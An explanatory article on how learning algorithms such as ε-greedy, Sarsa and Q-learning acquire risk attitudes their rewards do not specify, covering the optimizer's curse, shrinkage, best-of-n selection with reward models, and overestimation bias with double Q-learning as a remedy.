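# How learning algorithms give agents risk attitudes that their rewards do not specify

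## What does it mean for a learning algorithm to have an attitude to risk?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to play backgammon and Go, and related learning algorithms now recommend products and help decide who gets credit. Most of these methods aim for the highest average reward. An agent that compared options only by their average reward would have no reason to prefer either a safe option or a gamble with the same average. Yet trained agents often favour one of them, in many cases without anyone having designed them to.

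### Rewards, returns and policies

Sutton and Barto (2018) define four basic concepts in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the environment sends the agent a single number, the reward. The return is the total reward the agent collects from some point onwards, often with later rewards counting for a little less than earlier ones. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of the agent taking each available action in each situation. The value of an action is its expected return, meaning the average return over very many repetitions if the agent takes that action and then follows its policy.

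The agent has to estimate these averages, and the simplest way is to keep a running average of the returns that followed each action. This value estimate converges on the action's true expected return with unlimited repetitions, but it may be far off after a handful of tries. The agent can only act on its value estimates because it doesn't know the true expected returns.

Two small choices serve as examples. In the fair bet, from *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022), an agent chooses between a lever that always pays 0 and one that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both levers average 0. In the jackpot gamble, the agent chooses between a safe option that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 150 with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise nothing. The gamble averages 1.5, so an agent that compares only averages should take it, even though it will usually get nothing.

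### The certainty equivalent

A certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that an agent values as much as a given gamble. For a risk-neutral agent, it equals the gamble's average payoff. It is lower for a risk-averse agent, which will give up some average payoff to avoid the spread in payoffs, and higher for a risk-seeking agent.

Economists usually derive the certainty equivalent from a utility function u, which converts payoffs into a measure of satisfaction. The agent picks whichever option has the highest average utility. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, gives the formula for a random payoff X:

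certainty equivalent of X = u⁻¹(E[u(X)])

In words: convert each payoff to utility, take the average, and convert the result back into a payoff. If u bends downwards (a concave function), large payoffs add less and less satisfaction and the agent is risk-averse. If u bends upwards (a convex function), the agent is risk-seeking. A straight line gives risk neutrality, which O'Donoghue describes as the usual assumption in reinforcement learning. For the jackpot gamble the bend makes an enormous difference (own calculation):

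| Utility function | Average utility of the gamble | Certainty equivalent | Choice against a sure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x (risk-averse) | 0.122 | 0.015 | safe option |
| x (risk-neutral) | 1.5 | 1.5 | gamble |
| x² (risk-seeking) | 225 | 15 | gamble |

A square-root utility does not work for the fair bet, because one of the payoffs is negative. Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss*, consider the same bet and use an exponential utility, for which the certainty equivalent is −(1/α) log E[exp(−αX)], where α sets the degree of risk aversion. At α = 1 the fair bet is worth −0.43, so the agent would pay up to 0.43 to avoid it; at α = −1 it is worth +0.43 (own calculation). As α approaches 0, the value approaches the plain average. The exponential form is popular because, as O'Donoghue explains, it is the only utility apart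 from the plain average under which the certainty equivalents of independent payoffs add up. This is useful in reinforcement learning, which relies heavily on adding the value of the present step to the value of everything after it.

Most learning algorithms contain no utility function, but we can still find an agent's certainty equivalent for a gamble by varying a sure payoff until the agent switches between the two. The agent's effective risk attitude is the preference for or against spread in payoffs that its choices show, whatever produced that preference. "Attitude" here describes a pattern of behaviour and implies nothing about an inner state.

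A single choice in the fair bet doesn't show an agent's attitude to risk, since a risk-neutral agent may break a tie either way. Haupt and Narayanan therefore call an algorithm risk-neutral if, in the long run, it chooses actions with equal average payoffs equally often. This is stricter than requiring it to rank actions by their averages. A program that always broke ties in favour of the left-hand lever would fail the definition even though it was indifferent to spread, which is a good reason to swap the levers between trials. In the jackpot gamble, an agent that refuses despite having accurate estimates has a certainty equivalent below 1 and is risk-averse. An agent that accepts could be neutral, risk-seeking or mildly risk-averse, and only a higher safe payoff would distinguish these.

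### Outcome risk, estimate uncertainty and choice spread

"Risk" can mean several things, and a learning algorithm can respond to them quite differently. Outcome risk, which the technical literature calls aleatoric, is chance variation in the payoff of an action once the agent has chosen it. Estimate uncertainty, which the literature calls epistemic, is error in the learner's estimate of the action's average payoff. O'Donoghue illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips narrow down the probability of heads, but the next flip stays just as random. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) uses arcade games. The designer of a game-playing agent may not know in advance which game it will face, and experience of the game can remove that uncertainty, but no amount of experience will let the agent predict the random shape of the next piece in Tetris.

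Outcome risk increases estimate uncertainty, so the two are easy to confuse. A single play has a standard deviation of 1 for the fair bet and about 14.9 for the jackpot gamble. After 100 plays, the typical error in the average is 0.1 for the fair bet and about 1.5 for the jackpot gamble, which is about three times the gap of 0.5 between the gamble and the safe option (own calculation). An algorithm that avoids or favours poorly measured actions will therefore look as if it avoids or favours outcome risk, at least until it has enough data. O'Donoghue's algorithm, K-learning, deliberately gives the agent a risk-seeking utility over its estimate uncertainty, so that the agent tries actions it has not yet measured well. This effect weakens as the estimates improve.

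Choice spread is variation in payoff across the actions that a policy can choose between. Suppose the fair bet's two payoffs were split between two levers, so that one always gave 1 and the other always gave −1. An agent could then earn 1 every time by pulling the first lever. Because an agent can benefit from variety among its options by choosing the better ones, an agent that seeks out situations with widely varying options may be doing what a risk-neutral agent should.

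Much the same mathematics describes choice spread and outcome risk. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have applied the same exponential certainty equivalent both to actions and to chance observations, with a separate parameter for each. The risk-seeking value of 0.43 from above is too high for the fair bet, which averages 0, and too low for a free choice between the two fixed levers, which is worth 1. Whether such a formula expresses a taste for gambling depends on whether chance or the agent determines the payoff.

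### The fixed-reward test

Researchers can test whether a risk attitude comes from the learning algorithm by keeping the reward function fixed, offering options whose average rewards are equal or known, and changing only the algorithm. If the agent's choices change, the reward function cannot explain the difference.

Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested a learner that updates its value estimates much as usual, except that a parameter β makes it respond more strongly to outcomes worse than its estimates (β below 0) or better than them (β above 0). At β = 0 the rule is the ordinary risk-neutral one. They trained five agents, with β from −1 to 1, on a game with two levers and twenty rounds. One lever paid a fixed amount, and the other paid a random amount from a bell curve with a variance of one half. The researchers varied the fixed payoff and the average risky payoff from game to game,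 and shuffled the positions of the levers. They then recorded which lever each agent chose in the last round for every combination of payoffs.

A risk-neutral agent is indifferent when the fixed payoff equals the risky lever's average payoff, so its line of indifference is the diagonal. The distance of an agent's line from that diagonal is its risk premium, the amount of average payoff it gives up to avoid spread or to get it. In the paper's theory, the certainty equivalent for bell-curve payoffs is the average plus β/2 times the variance, so β = −1 should lower the value of the risky lever by a quarter of a point (own calculation). As β rose, the lines mostly moved in the predicted direction, from risk-averse to risk-seeking.

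The agents with negative β chose more or less at random over a large range of payoffs, in a way that seemed to depend only on the risky lever, and Delétang and colleagues had no clear explanation. The agent with β = 0, which its designers had set to be neutral, came out slightly risk-averse. They attributed this to the random exploratory moves that the agents made during training, though they did not test that explanation. If they are right, the agent acquired a small risk attitude from the way it learned. The experiment also does not fully separate outcome risk from estimate uncertainty, because the agent knows the fixed payoff after one pull but still has only a rough estimate of the risky average after twenty rounds.

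### Where an attitude can come from

The most obvious source of a risk attitude is the reward itself. Suppose a designer wants an agent to earn money but sets its reward to the square root of each sum. In the jackpot gamble, with payoffs in money, the safe option now yields an average reward of 1 and the gamble an average of 0.12. A learner that is perfectly risk-neutral about reward will therefore refuse the gamble, which makes it risk-averse about money. The learning procedure does not contribute to this aversion.

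Training can also add something to the objective or replace the average with another quantity, often specifically to change the agent's attitude to risk. Udovichenko and colleagues replace the expected return with the exponential certainty equivalent because in fields such as finance and healthcare a high average can hide unacceptable losses. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports that all existing work on incorporating risk changed the rewards, the probabilities of what happens next, or both. But engineers also add terms to the objective for reasons unrelated to risk, for example a bonus for random behaviour or a penalty for departing from a reference policy (a fixed policy, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning). These terms can still change how an agent treats gambles.

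The remaining source of risk attitudes is the learning process, through its errors, its shortage of data and the shape of its updates. A small change to the updates is enough, as shown by a rule that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002 and Delétang and colleagues describe. An ordinary learner moves its estimate a small fraction of the way towards each new payoff. The modified rule leaves the payoffs unchanged but multiplies that move by 1 − κ if the payoff was at least as high as the estimate and by 1 + κ if it was lower. For the fair bet, the upward and downward moves balance when the estimate equals −κ, so a learner with κ = 0.2 values the bet at −0.2 even though its average payoff is 0. In the jackpot gamble, the same κ lowers the estimate from 1.5 to almost exactly 1, and any κ above about 0.202 makes the learner take the safe option (own calculation).

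Mihatsch and Neuneier built that imbalance in on purpose, but learners can also acquire one by accident. Haupt and Narayanan prove that ε-greedy, a common algorithm that usually picks the action that looks best and occasionally a random one, comes to choose the sure 0 over the fair bet with probability approaching one. This matters when inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, because a bent reward, an added term and a lopsided update can all lead an agent to refuse the bet.

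### Choices during training and choices afterwards

An agent in training makes some moves at random to learn about them, which makes its attitude to risk harder to identify. Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, with the same reward, on a task where an agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping over the edge gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The only randomness comes from the agent, which moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning estimates the return as if the agent will take the best-looking action from the next step on, and it learns the short path along the edge. Sarsa estimates the return from the actions the agent actually takes, including random ones, and it learns a longer path away from the edge. Q-learning collects less reward during training because the agent keeps falling off the cliff.

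Both methods go by averages, but they estimate the averages of different behaviour, which is why Sarsa looks more cautious. An agent that moves at random one time in ten, with four directions to choose from, has a 2.5 per cent chance of falling at each step along the edge. This adds an average penalty of 2.5 to the usual 1 for each step. Walking one row further away adds two steps to the whole journey (own calculation). An agent that moves at random this often should therefore stay further from the edge, even if it is neutral about risk.

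In another of Delétang and colleagues' experiments, agents crossed a grid to a reward while trying to stay out of water, and half the time a gust of wind pushed them in a random direction. The risk-averse agent took the longest route, the risk-seeking agent went right along the water, and the risk-neutral agent took a path between the two and had the highest average return. The danger in this experiment came from the environment and would still be present after training, whereas in the cliff example it came from the agent's own exploration.

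Sutton and Barto note that both methods would converge on the short path if the random moves were gradually phased out during learning. Suppose instead that the engineers keep one move in ten random until learning ends, then freeze Sarsa's value estimates and switch exploration off. The agent no longer makes random moves, but its estimates still reflect them, so it keeps taking the long path.

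## Why does picking the highest estimate favour poorly measured options?

The frozen Sarsa agent underrates the path along the edge, but errors can also change an agent's choices when its estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repeated measurements. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate. An estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is positive, so the highest estimate tends to be too high. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect this name and warned that anyone who takes such estimates at face value should expect disappointment on average.

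### How choosing biases unbiased estimates

A blog post on their article, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), gives a short proof. Write μ for an option's true value and V for its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. The agent's surprise is the true value of the option it chose minus the estimate, and

μₖ − Vₖ ≤ μₖ − Vₘ ≤ μₘ − Vₘ

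The left-hand step holds because Vₖ is at least as high as Vₘ, and the right-hand step holds because no option is worth more than m. Which option is m does not depend on the estimates, so the error in its estimate averages zero. The average surprise is therefore at most zero, and it is negative if errors can lead the agent to choose a worse option.

In Smith and Winkler's example, three options each have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks it expects 0.85 on average but gets 0. More options give more chances of a large error. With 30 options, the overestimate is about twice the standard deviation, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. In Q-learning, which builds each estimate partly from the highest estimate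 at the next step, the overestimate can spread back through a sequence of choices.

The overestimate shrinks as the true values move apart, because the choice then depends less on luck. Smith and Winkler first published wrong figures for how fast it shrinks, and in their correction (2007) they attributed the mistake to an error in the simulation. The table shows some of the original and corrected figures for three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart.

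| Distance between true values | Overestimate, as first published | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The correction does not affect the example of three equal options. But an agent that picks the best option 92 per cent of the time still overestimates the value of its choice by about a fifth of a standard deviation, four times as much as Smith and Winkler first reported.

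### When the errors tilt the choice

If the agent has measured all its options equally well and knows nothing else about them, the curse affects only what it expects to get, and the option with the highest estimate is still its best choice. A statistics blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, attributes the problem to the naive forecast, not the decisions. A preference for uncertain options can appear only when some estimates are noisier than others, and even then it depends on the number of options.

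If two options are both worth 0, but one is measured with a standard error of 0.1 and the other with a standard error of 1, the noisy estimate is as likely to fall below the precise one as above it, so the agent chooses each option half the time. If the true values differ, noise pushes the choice towards an even split, so the agent picks the better option less often. For example, an agent that compares the average of 100 plays of the jackpot gamble with the sure 1 takes the gamble, which is better but poorly measured, only about 63 per cent of the time (own calculation).

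Suppose an agent has ten options, all worth 0, and has measured five of them to within 0.1 and five to within 1. The highest of the five precise estimates averages 0.12. The agent picks a well-measured option only if all five noisy estimates fall below the highest precise one. Each does so about 55 per cent of the time, so all five do about 5 per cent of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). The agent therefore picks a poorly measured option about 95 per cent of the time (own calculation). Each noisy estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but because the agent picks the highest estimate, one overestimate among the five is usually enough.

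### From estimate uncertainty to outcome risk

The agent in this example favours options whose estimates are uncertain. If it plays every option equally often, the options with more variable payoffs have noisier estimates, so it also favours options with riskier outcomes.

An agent has ten levers, of which five always pay 0 and five each give the fair bet, paying 1 or −1. It pulls every lever 25 times and then picks the one with the highest average. An odd number of fair bets cannot average exactly 0, so each fair-bet lever has an even chance of a positive average. The chance that at least one has a positive average is 1 − 1/32, or 97 per cent (own calculation). The agent then picks a fair-bet lever and looks risk-seeking, although it compares only averages. It would fail Haupt and Narayanan's test of risk neutrality however many times it pulled each lever, because the true values are equal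 and any positive average is higher than the safe levers' 0.

Exact ties are rare in practice. If the sure levers pay 0.05 instead of 0, the agent still picks a fair bet 88 per cent of the time after 25 plays of each lever, but only about 3 per cent of the time after 2,500 (own calculation). An experimenter can therefore distinguish this effect from that of a convex utility function by collecting more data, since the effect of a convex utility function would remain. The test works best if the experimenter decides how often the agent plays each lever, because an agent that makes its own choices collects less data on levers with low estimates.

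### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution that describes how the true values of such options vary before anyone has measured them. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is

corrected estimate = m + α(V − m), where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here m is the mean of the prior, τ is its standard deviation, and σ is the standard deviation of the error in V. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every estimate towards m. A precise estimate hardly moves, while an estimate with σ equal to τ moves halfway to m.

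Shrinkage can reverse a ranking. Let m be 0 and τ be 1. One option has an estimate of 1.0 with an error of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 1.8 with an error of 1. The corrected values are 0.99 and 0.90, so the agent now takes the precise option instead of the noisy one (own calculation). A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a similar choice between boxes of gold coins. One box has a nearly exact label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60.

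The correction works because the corrected estimate is the average true value given the data. Choosing the highest corrected estimate adds no bias, because the choice depends only on data the agent has already accounted for. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also proves that an agent choosing by corrected estimates does at least as well on average as one choosing by raw estimates.

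A corrected agent may still look averse to uncertainty. If the true values of the ten options instead vary with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best option is equally likely to be in the well-measured or the poorly measured group. An agent that uses raw estimates picks a poorly measured option about 66 per cent of the time, while the corrected agent does so about 34 per cent of the time (own calculation). The corrected agent still chooses purely by averages, and it favours the well-measured group because it can tell which of those options are good.

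These results assume that the agent has the right prior. In the earlier case, where all ten options are worth 0, an agent that assumes τ = 1 still picks a poorly measured option 92 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent without any correction. If it assumes τ = 0.1, the figure drops to 8 per cent (own calculation). Depending on the prior, the same formula can leave the attraction almost unchanged or turn it into avoidance. The 2019 post suggests that some of the bias survives because people's priors reflect ignorance and so are generally too wide. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) estimates the prior from a large collection of similar studies, but an agent facing a new kind of choice may have no such collection.

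Another remedy, which needs no prior, is for the agent to make two independent estimates of every option, choose with one and predict the payoff with the other. The 2019 post shows that this prediction is unbiased, because the errors that decided the choice do not affect the second estimate. But the agent still chooses using a noisy estimate, so it still favours poorly measured options.

Even the prediction fails if both estimates share a systematic error. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined this problem for statistical models that predict what would have happened under a different decision. They designed a simulation of assigning refugees to cities in which no method could beat random assignment, but a published evaluation method that relies on such a model still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent.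 They also proved that splitting the data between two models does not prevent such false gains, because both models can be wrong in the same direction.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Language-model engineers often pick the highest estimate on purpose. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) rates each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As they raised n from 1 to 512, the accuracy of the selected answers peaked at 79.3 per cent, then fell to 71.5 per cent at n = 512.

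The simplest form of the optimizer's curse does not explain that fall. If true values and errors follow bell curves and every score is equally noisy, a larger n raises both the overestimate and the winner's true value (own calculation). A fall suggests that errors are much larger for some answers than for others, or that they tend upwards. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and a larger n produces more of these. In one of their examples, a long but incorrect answer to a laundry problem scored highest out of 1,000.

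One remedy is a form of pessimism, which in reinforcement learning means lowering the estimated value of options that the learner knows little about. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It makes larger errors on unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the reward model's score may be unreliable. The new score is the reward model's score minus λ times the squared error, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

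| Problems | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, selecting answers without the reward model worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, since the penalty is lower for answers in the required format and the incorrect laundry answer wasn't in that format. The experiment also used only one small language model to write the answers.

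The penalty is cruder than shrinkage because it lowers the score of every unfamiliar answer, whereas shrinkage moves low estimates up and high ones down towards the prior mean. A large enough λ will make the system reject unfamiliar answers that are better on average, which is in effect aversion to estimate uncertainty. Outcome risk is not involved, because an answer the system has already written is either right or wrong.

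### Programs that keep their own improvements

The same selection error can build up when a program repeatedly edits itself. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four rewrites, scores them on a small set of test questions, and keeps the highest-scoring one if it beats the current version. The loop uses the same questions every round, as most such systems do.

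A rewrite's measured gain depends only on the questions whose results it changes. If it changes a share q of the results without changing true accuracy, the error in the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(q/n) for n questions. With 16 questions, that is about 6 percentage points if the rewrite changes 5 per cent of the results and about 16 points if it changes 40 per cent (own calculation). Bold rewrites, which change many results, are therefore measured less precisely, and the loop should favour them over cautious rewrites of equal value. This preference is inferred from the formula, while Hu and Tang's experiments measure how far the loops overstate their progress.

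The main study tested hypotheses fixed in advance, using two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with eight random seeds per condition. It measured real accuracy on 600 questions kept out of the loop. The loop's final score exceeded real accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Larger question sets did not produce better instructions on GSM8K, but they did on a task of classifying questions by topic, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

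Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, an existing tool for improving instructions. They started it from a program it had already optimised, with 16 questions for choosing between versions. On two classification tasks it reported improvements of 25 points, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Shrinkage suggests a stricter rule for keeping changes. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposals improved on the current version, so the prior mean for a change should be negative. If proposals lower accuracy by 2 points on average, and the standard deviation is 4 points for their true effects and 8 points for measurement error, the loop should keep a change only when its measured gain exceeds 8 points (own calculation from Hu and Tang's formula). Yet when Hu and Tang tried a rule of this kind, with a prior from pilot runs, it ended 2.1 points below the simple keep-if-better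 rule on average (p = 0.06).

The likely reason is that the current version's score is partly due to luck on the same questions, though Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. A new rewrite has to beat that inflated score, so the simple rule is already stricter than it looks. Adding a further threshold may block real improvements.

Their most successful remedy corrects the reported gain but doesn't change which versions the loop selects. It scores the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop has never used for selection. This removes the average bias and reduces the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many of the gains.

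## How does Q-learning turn estimation error into risk-seeking?

An agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overestimate the value of its choice. Each Q-learning update uses the highest estimate to revise another, so errors about the end of a task can change what the agent does at the beginning. The agent may then give up a sure payoff for gambles that lose on average, even though the algorithm is designed only to maximize expected return.

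### How an overestimate travels backwards

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with a value estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation, or state, s. This is an estimate of the return if the agent takes that action and then makes the best possible choices. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then updates the table:

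Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q-learning moves its estimate towards a target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted highest estimate in the new state. This target lets the agent learn from each step without waiting for the task to end. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

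Suppose a state has three actions, all worth 0, with estimates of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. The errors average to zero, but the maximum is 0.4. Any action that leads to this state gets a target that is 0.4γ too high, and repeated updates raise its estimate by about that much. That estimate may then be the maximum in its own state, which raises the targets of actions one step earlier. If the agent tries the action estimated at 0.4 again, that estimate will probably fall, but once it drops below 0.3, the estimate of 0.3 becomes the maximum.

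Thrun and Schwartz first analysed this effect in 1993, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) summarises their result. If a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimates are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1). With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 0.78. If every later state adds an error of that size, the overestimate builds up to about 15.5 (own calculation). *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes this build-up as a positive feedback loop. Discounting keeps the total finite here, because each step back passes on only 95 per cent of the overestimate.

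### A losing route that looks profitable

Researchers call this error "maximisation bias". Sutton and Barto illustrate it with a task that starts in state A. Going right ends the task with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, where the agent chooses among many actions. Each action ends the task with a reward drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a variance of 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, whatever the agent does in B.

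The agent moves at random one time in ten, so exploration alone would send it left 5 per cent of the time. Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. Even in the long run it went left about 10 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as exploration required. With many actions in B, a few lucky rewards are enough to make one of them look profitable, and Q-learning uses the highest estimate in B to update the value of going left from A. The agent looks risk-seeking because it turns down a sure 0 for a gamble worth −0.1 on average.

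Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) contains a more extreme case, in simulated roulette. The player can place any of 170 bets of $1 or walk away, which pays $0 and ends the game. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and returns the player to the same table. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, it valued all the bets at between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent that acted on these estimates would never walk away.

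Q-learning valued a bet on a single number within four cents of a bet on a colour, although the standard deviation of the payoff is about $5.76 for the single number and $1 for the colour (own calculation). Every bet leads back to the same table, so the target for every bet includes the same inflated maximum. Walking away has no next state, so its estimate stays at 0. The agent therefore overrates staying at the table, where it has many noisy options, but does not particularly favour the riskier bets.

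### When the bias changes a choice

If Q-learning raised every estimate by the same amount, the agent's choices would not change, as Van Hasselt and colleagues point out. An experiment in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) supports this. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network instead of a table, to balance a pole on a moving cart. The correct value of the starting state was about 181. The network overestimated it by 1,459, but the agent balanced the pole well.

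The bias changes a choice only if it differs between the options. It tends to be larger when an option leads to more actions or to noisier ones, and it is absent when an option ends the task immediately. In tests of risk attitude, the safe option often ends the task while the risky one leads to further choices, so the bias can favor the risky option. If an experimenter let both options lead to states with equally many, equally noisy actions, the bias would cancel out, and any remaining preference would need another explanation.

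A variant of the jackpot gamble shows how much the number of actions matters. An agent can take a sure 1 or enter a room with ten levers, each of which pays 50 with probability 1 in 100 and otherwise nothing. Each lever averages 0.5, so the agent should take the sure 1. After 25 plays of each lever, however, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one has paid out, and that lever's average payoff is then at least 2. An agent that values each lever by its average payoff so far, and the room by its best lever, will then enter. With only one lever, the chance would be 22 per cent (own calculation), even though each play carries the same outcome risk.

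This attraction differs from the deliberate optimism of an algorithm such as K-learning, because that optimism fades as the estimates improve. Van Hasselt notes that Q-learning can still overrate actions after many thousands of trials, and by more than any realistic degree of optimism would produce.

### Whether more data removes the bias

In Q-learning with a table, more data eventually removes the bias. The estimates converge on the true values with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. If state B in Sutton and Barto's example had ten actions and the agent used plain averages, the highest estimate would average below 0 after about 240 plays of each action (own calculation).

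But convergence can be extremely slow. In the roulette experiment, the step size at the nth update was 1/n. If all the bets share an overestimate and there is no further noise, each target includes 95 per cent of that overestimate, so the nth update removes only 5/n per cent of what is left. More than half would remain after 100,000 updates, and reducing it to a tenth of its original size would take about 10²⁰ updates (own calculation). When van Hasselt used a step size that shrank more slowly, 1/n^0.8, the estimates after 100,000 rounds were lower, at about $9.60, but still far too high.

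Engineers often keep the step size constant, which prevents the noise from averaging out completely. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) derives an upper bound on the average error for this case. Part of the bound depends on the step size and doesn't shrink with more updates. The bound doesn't prove that any error remains, but the paper also shows that the estimates never fall below the true values on average, provided the initial errors average zero.

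A second version of Sutton and Barto's task shows how much the step size matters. In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) gave state B eight actions, with rewards spread evenly within 1 of the average, and used a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1. When the average was −0.1, Q-learning did learn to go right. If the agent tried all the actions equally often, the highest estimate in B would average about −0.04 in this version, compared with about +0.25 with the original step size and ten actions (own calculation). The real bias is probably smaller, because the agent tries the highest-rated action most often and so corrects that estimate sooner.

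The bias can persist in a neural network even when the data contain no noise, because the network makes errors when it generalises from the states it has seen to others. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed this with an example in which, in any given state, ten actions had the same true value. They fitted a curve for each action to exact values at a few sampled states. The curves differed between samples, so the highest of the ten was nearly always above the true value. More flexible curves fitted the samples better but overestimated more at other states.

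They also proved that overestimation does not require random noise. If a state has m equally good actions, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). More data helps only if it shrinks the errors, and a network's estimates may stay wrong in states that rarely appear in its training data.

The same researchers then trained DQN on Atari video games, whose outcomes are not random, and compared its estimates with the returns that its best policy collected. The estimates ended up too high in all six games that they show in detail. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell when the overestimation began. These results show that the bias can damage a policy, but they provide little evidence about outcome risk, because the games had none. Any preference that the bias creates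 in such a game is for actions whose values the network estimates badly.

### Choosing with one table and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, builds the method of choosing with one estimate and predicting with another into every update. It keeps two tables, A and B, and tosses a coin at each step to decide which to update. To update table A, it finds the action that table A rates highest in the new state, but takes that action's value from table B:

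Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α [r + γ Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest estimate in table A, and the two tables learn from different experiences. In Sutton and Barto's example, the bias had almost no effect on double Q-learning. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning's estimates approached the true values much faster than Q-learning's did.

Double Q-learning can instead underestimate values. Van Hasselt proves that even if each table is right on average, the double estimate averages less than the best action's value whenever table A might pick an inferior action. Suppose a state has one action worth 1 and one worth 0, and every estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The state is worth 1 to an agent that chooses correctly. Q-learning's maximum averages 1.20, while the double estimate averages 0.76, because table A picks the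 better action 76 per cent of the time (own calculation). A learner relying on the average double estimate would wrongly choose a sure 0.9 over entering this state. However, 0.76 would be an accurate forecast for an agent that had to keep choosing with the same noisy table.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that double Q-learning and self-correcting Q-learning, two variants designed to reduce Q-learning's overestimation, gave large underestimates on a grid of nine squares. Each step gives −12 or +10 with equal probability, an average of −1, and reaching the goal gives 5. The best policy is worth about 0.36 from the starting square. Q-learning estimated this value at 14.75, double Q-learning at −7.58, and self-correcting Q-learning at −6.68. Ordinary Q-learning came within 0.1 of the correct value when they fixed the step size at 0.05, but they chose that setting after trying several on the same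 grid. In van Hasselt's earlier experiment on this grid, double Q-learning's estimates were hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but it found much better policies.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli also observed cautious behaviour in blackjack. Both double and self-correcting Q-learning tended to stand instead of drawing another card, and they earned less than the other learners. Standing ends the player's turn, so the agent learns its value directly from payoffs. Drawing usually leads to another decision, whose value the agent must estimate, and underestimating that value makes drawing look worse. Since both actions have random payoffs, the agent seems averse to continuing rather than to outcome risk. The average bias cannot fully explain this caution, because self-correcting Q-learning underestimated the value of the game by only 0.001.

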